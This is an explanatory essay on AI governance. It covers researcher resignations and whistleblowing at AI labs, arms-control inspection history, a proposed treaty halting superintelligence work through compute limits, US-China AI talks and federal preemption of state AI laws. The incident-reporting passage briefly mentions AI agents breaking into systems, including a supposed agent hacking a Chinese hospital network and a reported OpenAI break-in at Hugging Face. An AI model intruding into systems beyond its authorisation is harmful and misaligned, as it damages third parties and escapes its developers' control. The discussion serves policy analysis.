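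The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* describes a proposal by the council's speaker, Julie Menin, to give whistleblowers a share of the penalties recovered from AI companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers up to 30% of the penalties in financial misconduct cases. But 30% of California's $1 million maximum fine would be $300,000, less than many senior AI researchers earn in a year. A reward would be worth the risk to them only if the fines were much larger.

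### When dissenters leave

Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can complain, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. If leaving is easy, they may not bother to complain. Loyalty keeps them from leaving and gives them more reason to speak up.

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he raised his concerns with his superiors at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety role, but decided that even safety work there would make him complicit in the AI race. He resigned publicly in early September 2026, writing that neither company was acting responsibly. His announcement had more than 115 million views within days.

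Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he feared pressure to race would lead companies to "skip steps in the oversight process", though he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he considered the safety work inadequate to the pressure around it but did not call it fake. He did not accuse the company of breaking its rules. His resignation therefore reflects his view that the procedures were too weak, and it is not evidence that anyone evaded them.

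Resigning is a sign of sincerity because it costs the person money. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and staff must stay for six before their shares vest, so he gave up equity in a company about to go public. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the equity is good evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right, since he had been at Anthropic only briefly and did not work on its safety procedures.

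Two colleagues who stayed made Coxon's claims more credible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Both knew far more than Coxon about Anthropic's safety work. They wrote this while still employed, which suggests that the company tolerates public criticism, at least about the danger of the technology, though criticising a particular release would be a harder test of that tolerance.

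Leaving can also change what people think. Shaya Zarkesh, who led an infrastructure team at Anthropic, published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) about three months after he left. He writes that hundreds of conversations outside the company strengthened doubts he already had. He argues that if staff believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. Here loyalty discourages staff from speaking up, because the better they think of their company, the more they may forgive. Zarkesh can criticise more freely as an outsider, but he may also feel a need to justify leaving, and people who left contentedly seldom write open letters.

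Other researchers left after different disagreements. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026. In his letter, quoted by Global News, he wrote that he had found it hard to let values govern actions, but also that he was proud of his work and wanted to study poetry. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), Alex Turner of Google DeepMind got more than 250 employees to back a petition against a Pentagon contract that he thought lacked binding limits, and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative. He resigned in July after Google signed the deal. His dispute was about how a customer could use the models, but he had voiced his objections about as fully as an employee can.

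Hirschman warned that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives the organisation of its most useful critics. Suppose five people review each release at an AI company, and two of them are sceptics. Each sceptic has a 40% chance of spotting and raising a given fault, and each of the others has a 10% chance. If they work independently, there is about a 74% chance that at least one of them will raise it. If both sceptics resign and the company replaces them with people like the other three, that chance falls to 41%, even though the rules haven't changed and the reviews may go more smoothly.

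A public resignation can, however, help people outside the company. Hirschman noted that nobody can fully escape a harm that affects everyone, so someone who quits over such a harm still has a reason to speak. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, though chief executives' calls for a slowdown came within days and added to that attention. By 5 October Coxon was testifying before New York's city council. He probably influenced lawmakers more in a month than he would have as one of the hundreds of Anthropic staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier", but he can no longer see whether Anthropic skips a step in its safety procedures.

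A company can still learn from staff who leave with objections to its safety procedures. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in ways that would discourage former employees from raising safety concerns, so they can speak publicly. It could also invite each departing researcher to tell the board which procedures they thought too weak and which they thought pointless, and share the board's reply with the staff who carry out those procedures. Some of those staff will have the same doubts and will be deciding whether to raise them.

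## Governments that accept inspection

States are harder to bind than companies or their staff, because no court or police force has reliable power over them. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise war, but its five permanent members can veto any action against themselves. Yet governments have let foreign officials, sometimes from hostile countries, inspect their missile factories and uranium plants.

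A government may admit inspectors so that it can inspect a rival in return, because nobody would otherwise believe that it has nothing to hide, or because it fears what will happen if it refuses. All of these reasons can fade, so a government that admits inspectors may later expel them.

### Managing breaches or punishing them

In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states tend to keep their treaties because governments negotiate them to suit their own interests, following an agreed rule saves reconsidering every decision, and officials feel they ought to keep their country's word. The Chayeses thought most breaches were not deliberate, because treaties are often vague and some governments lack the money, experts or control over their own companies to carry them out. They therefore wanted treaty bodies to manage breaches by collecting reports,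 clarifying rules and helping governments that struggled. They regarded sanctions as expensive, rare and often ineffective.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom agreed in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly comply with treaties and that punishment is rare, but thought this was because most treaties require little that governments would not have done anyway. They defined a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires and what a state would do without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating, and the larger the penalty needed to prevent it.

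Suppose a treaty requires two rivals to cut their missiles from 1,000 each to 950, and each had already planned to scrap 50 old ones. Both will comply without inspectors. If a second treaty requires a cut to 50, a government that secretly keeps 100 extra missiles will have three times as many as a rival that complies. Compliance with the first treaty therefore doesn't show that either government would comply with the second.

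Compliance rates cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect them to be high. It would support the Chayeses if states kept a deep treaty although nobody could punish a breach, or if breaches stopped once someone clarified the rule or paid for the work needed to comply. Concealed breaches would count against them, because a government that is merely confused or short of money has little to hide. Evidence of what states do when a treaty becomes much more burdensome after they sign it would also help.

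Ronald Mitchell's 1994 study of oil tankers comes close to a direct test because it compares two rules with the same purpose. One rule limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. The other required owners to fit equipment, such as separate tanks for ballast water, that made most discharges unnecessary. Nearly all owners fitted the equipment, even though it was far more expensive than keeping to the discharge limit, which many crews went on exceeding. Inspectors could see the equipment in port and detain a ship that lacked it, but nobody was watching ships at sea. An expensive rule can therefore work if breaches are easy to detect and punish, which supports Downs and his colleagues. But the rule's designers achieved this by requiring something easy to check, without raising any fines.

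States that sign a treaty may already have intended to do what it requires. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries which had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting currency payments imposed fewer restrictions than others. Jana von Stein revisited the question in 2005 and concluded that much of the difference came from which countries had chosen to sign.

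### Soviet inspectors in Utah

For decades the Soviet Union treated on-site inspection as legalised spying. In talks on banning nuclear tests in the early 1960s, it offered two or three inspections a year, but the United States wanted at least seven. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that needed no inspections because it left underground tests legal.

Mikhail Gorbachev changed this policy. In December 1987 he and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side could check the other's declared stocks, watch it destroy them, and visit listed sites at short notice, at first up to 20 times a year. Each could also station inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for up to 13 years. Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, and American inspectors went to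 Votkinsk, where the factory that had assembled the banned SS-20 still made a permitted missile with a similar-looking stage. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the INF Treaty, but Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, and the treaty removed American missiles in West Germany that could strike Soviet territory within minutes. Nobody can measure how much the treaty constrained him, because that depends on what he would have done with the SS-20s without it.

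American negotiators had proposed inspections anywhere at short notice, but Washington reduced its demand in 1987 when Moscow showed that it might agree. US intelligence agencies and weapons manufacturers did not want Soviet inspectors in their own sensitive plants, so the treaty covered only listed sites. Reciprocity made the treaty easier for Moscow to accept but weakened it, since neither government would allow on its own territory the inspections it wanted to carry out on the other's.

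In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it and later said that the missile's range fell just short of 500 kilometres, the lower limit of the ban. Russia also accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. Meetings of the treaty's commission for such disputes settled nothing. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container and launcher, but the United States stayed away, arguing that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at it. The next month the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

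Inspections had stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided. Even if they had continued, they might have missed the missile, because they covered only listed sites. American officials also complained that the treaty barred the United States from building missiles that China was free to build.

The treaty's history gives each side of the academic dispute some support. For 13 years officials resolved quarrels by talking, including one in 1990 over an X-ray machine that Americans used to check a container at Votkinsk. But if the American accusation was right, Russia later broke the treaty deliberately and hid the breach. Vladimir Putin had complained since 2007 that the treaty barred Russia from having missiles that its neighbours were building. The worst penalty available was the end of the treaty, which he may have minded very little.

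### What inspectors missed in Iraq

When Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), it promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They mostly checked that the nuclear material Iraq had declared was still there, and they found nothing seriously wrong.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go wherever they asked. Within months they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha near those earlier inspectors had visited. In June 1991, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment. In September, Iraqi forces held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days after it found documents about the weapons programme.

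Iraq knowingly broke its promise, spent heavily on doing so and concealed the work, so neither a vague treaty nor a lack of staff explains these breaches. After the war it complied grudgingly, under sanctions and the threat of force, admitting what inspectors were about to find.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to join. States that join declare much more, including enrichment research and the manufacture of parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit any part of a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples that may reveal undeclared work. Governments can cover sensitive equipment under a provision called managed access.

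About 140 states have brought the protocol into force. Most of them have no enrichment plants and lost little by joining. Germany and Japan gave up more, because their large nuclear industries have commercial secrets to protect. Iran, the country that most worried inspectors, offered and withdrew access as part of its negotiations. It applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003, stopped in 2006, resumed in 2016 under its nuclear deal with six powers, and stopped again in 2021.

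The NPT requires its other members to accept inspection, but not the five nuclear powers it recognises. German and Japanese companies feared in the 1960s that inspections would put them at a disadvantage. President Lyndon Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to the IAEA. The agency has inspected few of them since, and inspecting them would reveal nothing about American weapons. But the United States had accepted, at least in principle, the same burden on its civilian industry that it wanted its allies to bear.

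### Hidden centrifuges at Resende

Brazil ended its military's secret nuclear programme and in 1991 set up a joint agency with Argentina, its former rival, in which inspectors from each country check the other's plants. Brazil joined the NPT in 1998. In 2004, as it prepared to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, it put up panels that hid the centrifuges from IAEA inspectors. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the form used in fuel and, at much higher concentrations, in bombs. Brazil said the machines contained valuable industrial secrets developed by its navy. Some critics suspected it of hiding designs obtained abroad, and others worried that Iran would demand the same treatment.

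The inspectors needed to know whether Brazil was enriching only the uranium it had declared, and only to the level needed for fuel. They could find out most of this without seeing the centrifuges, by weighing the uranium that went in and came out, testing dust for highly enriched particles, and tracing pipes to check for hidden outlets. In late 2004 the two sides agreed that Brazil could keep the centrifuges covered but would show inspectors more of the surrounding pipes and valves. The plant opened in 2006.

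Partial access left some doubt, because seeing the centrifuges would have helped inspectors estimate the plant's capacity. If a plant can enrich twice as much uranium as its owner declared, the owner could run undeclared uranium through it between visits. Brazil still refuses to join the Additional Protocol, which would make undeclared uranium easier to find.

Resende is the kind of dispute the Chayeses had in mind. Brazil and the inspectors disagreed about what an agreement required, and they bargained until they reached an answer both could accept. But Brazil probably did not want to build a bomb in 2004, so the case is weak evidence about managed access in a country that does.

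### Winning consent at home

A government that agrees to foreign inspection also has to win support at home. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam compared this to playing two games at once, one with foreign negotiators and one with domestic groups that can reject the deal. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. In 1999 it rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, partly because opponents doubted that inspectors could detect small tests.

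Legislatures can also weaken a treaty as they approve it. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but the law implementing it allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. It also bars inspectors from sending samples out of the country for analysis. A rule that the president can set aside hardly binds the United States, and other governments can claim the same exemption.

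Most treaties require members to give notice before leaving, so that the others have time to respond. The NPT requires three months' notice, which is of little use if a country has already done most of the work on a weapon while it was a member. In 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea of hiding nuclear waste. North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, suspended the decision at the last moment, and left for good in 2003. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

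### A treaty to halt advanced AI

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a much deeper treaty than any of these. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

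Governments that joined would have to accept several restrictions.

- They would ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations, and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only with approval and monitoring.
- They would help to find existing AI chips, track new ones, and keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips (a common AI chip), or the equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
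- They would give inspectors continuing physical access to those facilities, at least until tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of the checking.
- They would outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could change the thresholds. The coalition could impose sanctions on countries that did not join.

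The proposed ban would start at a hundredth of the threshold that California's AI law sets for computing power used in training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods keep making models more capable with the same computing power.

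The proposal concentrates on chips because inspectors are unlikely to catch a short training run in progress and would have to find the chips first. If an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, sixteen of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A thousand secret H100s, costing about $31 million at the same price, could reach 10^24 in 12 days. As in Iraq, accurate inspections of declared sites would offer little protection against undeclared ones.

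An exit clause would also work badly. A government that left the treaty with 100,000 H100s intact could pass the limit of 10^24 operations in about three hours and reach 10^26 in under two weeks. Six months' notice would help only if the government also had to shut down or surrender chips before it left. Governments may never agree to that, because the chips also run services their economies use every day.

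Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan the world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also admit that the agreement could help authoritarian governments, though they think the present course carries more of that risk. They concede that no government currently has the political will to sign.

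The first objection is that a halt's burdens are far out of proportion to its benefits, a view likely to be held by people who think extinction is very unlikely or that researchers need stronger models to learn how to make AI safe. Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments already spend heavily to prevent much smaller disasters. Their answer depends on the risk being near 10% and on a halt reducing it by more than a less drastic treaty would.

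The ban on research would be hard to verify because, while training a large model takes thousands of chips, a few people with ordinary computers can think of a better algorithm. The authoritarian risk is most serious here, since governments would have to watch scientists and read their work to check for forbidden research. A narrower treaty that limited only computing power would be easier to verify but would become less effective as algorithms improved.

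Enforcement is the hardest part. By the logic of Downs and his colleagues, such a deep treaty needs severe penalties, and nobody could impose severe penalties on the United States or China except the other. Each would have to rely mainly on threatening to resume its own development. That threat might work if both governments thought superintelligence would kill them, because both would then prefer mutual restraint to a race. If either thought it could win the race safely, the threat would be weak.

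The treaty would also bind countries that had no say in its design. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before others did. Their plan therefore depends on all other countries joining. Those governments could reasonably ask why the two countries that led AI development should decide when it resumes.

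### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI. The Chinese commerce ministry said the two governments held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next in November, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match almost word for word except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

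Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that future US-China talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In November he said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. Such talks and shared testing methods would be useful, but neither requires a government to do anything.

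The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the Chinese account says only that AI should always remain under human control. Neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how it would check the other, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons,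 which the White House put in writing.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Days earlier, at the summit in Shenzhen, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The leaders' next opportunity to say more is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

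None of this binds either government. Either can end the talks without breaching an obligation, nobody is responsible for judging whether it kept its word, and the consequences of leaving are diplomatic. But small agreements can lead to larger ones. Soviet and American leaders had a hotline from 1963, long before they had inspectors in each other's factories. The dialogue may also survive disputes better because it requires so little. The leaders still met in Shenzhen in the week that the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips and China threatened to retaliate.

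The incident channel is the part closest to a working procedure. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into systems in either country.

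If an agent that an American company is testing breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, the White House can't warn Beijing unless the company reports the break-in. California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, and no federal law requires such reports from every large developer. Governments may also be tempted to say nothing, because admitting an incident may reveal what their models can do. The two governments could begin by reporting incidents that the other side is likely to discover anyway, since they would gain little by hiding these and would look hostile if they did.

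British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on an AI safety pact at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report on an article in Politico. Few people know what form the pact would take, and Burnham would need American and Chinese approval. One senior figure suggested starting with a coalition of willing countries. That group could agree on reporting and testing more easily, but the United States and China, which have the most capable models, might remain outside it.

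### Washington against the states

The US federal government is reluctant to accept international AI rules, and since 2025 it has also been trying to stop states from making their own. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can override (preempt) a state's AI rules by passing a statute. A president acting alone has much less power to do so.

In 2025 Congress considered a budget bill that included a ten-year halt to state AI laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the halt. In December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked for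 a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. It also reports that in July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, sought comment on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

The executive order directed federal officials to sue states and withhold money from them. It did not command the states to do anything, so a state that kept its law was not disobeying. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state law. A court ruling against the states would test whether they accept federal authority when they think it is wrong, but the administration had not won one by the end of November.

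In May 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had brought over it. The new law is based on notifying people, and EPIC says it removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they were not the only cause, since Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

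Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, and its governor signed it despite a veto request from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Governors of both parties asked Congress in November to let states continue protecting consumers, workers and children. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that they accepted federal control over risks of national and international scope. Their position would leave regulation of the most dangerous models largely to the federal government, although California, New York and Illinois have just passed laws on those models.

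The main bill in Congress began as an attempt to override those states. A bipartisan House draft in June would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports. In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

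Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill. The new version would set a federal minimum, overriding weaker state laws and leaving in place those that protect the public better. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

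A floor would satisfy states that want to do more, but it may leave companies with almost as many different rules as before. Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that companies need one standard for all 50 states, and that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that a three-year ban on state laws would be far too long for such a fast-changing technology. Both have a point. A company can comply with 50 different reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest, but it cannot comply with two laws that require opposite things.

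Someone would also have to decide which law protects people better. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, New York's 72-hour deadline would clearly survive. The comparison is harder if a state requires yearly audits by auditors the company chooses and the federal law requires an audit every two years by auditors the government assigns. The bill's drafters could give that decision to an agency or leave it to the courts, and until it was made, companies would have to guess which law applied.

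An AI treaty could settle the matter without the states' consent. The Supreme Court held in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) that a treaty, and a law that carries it out, can override state law even on subjects normally left to the states. But a treaty would need 67 votes if every senator voted, and Democrats will hold 56 seats in January, so at least 11 Republicans would have to vote for it.

The FRONTIER Act also needs Republican support. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House, short of the 290 needed to override a veto if every member votes, so the bill will probably need Trump's signature. Until Congress passes a law or a court rules against them, the laws in California, New York and Illinois stand.
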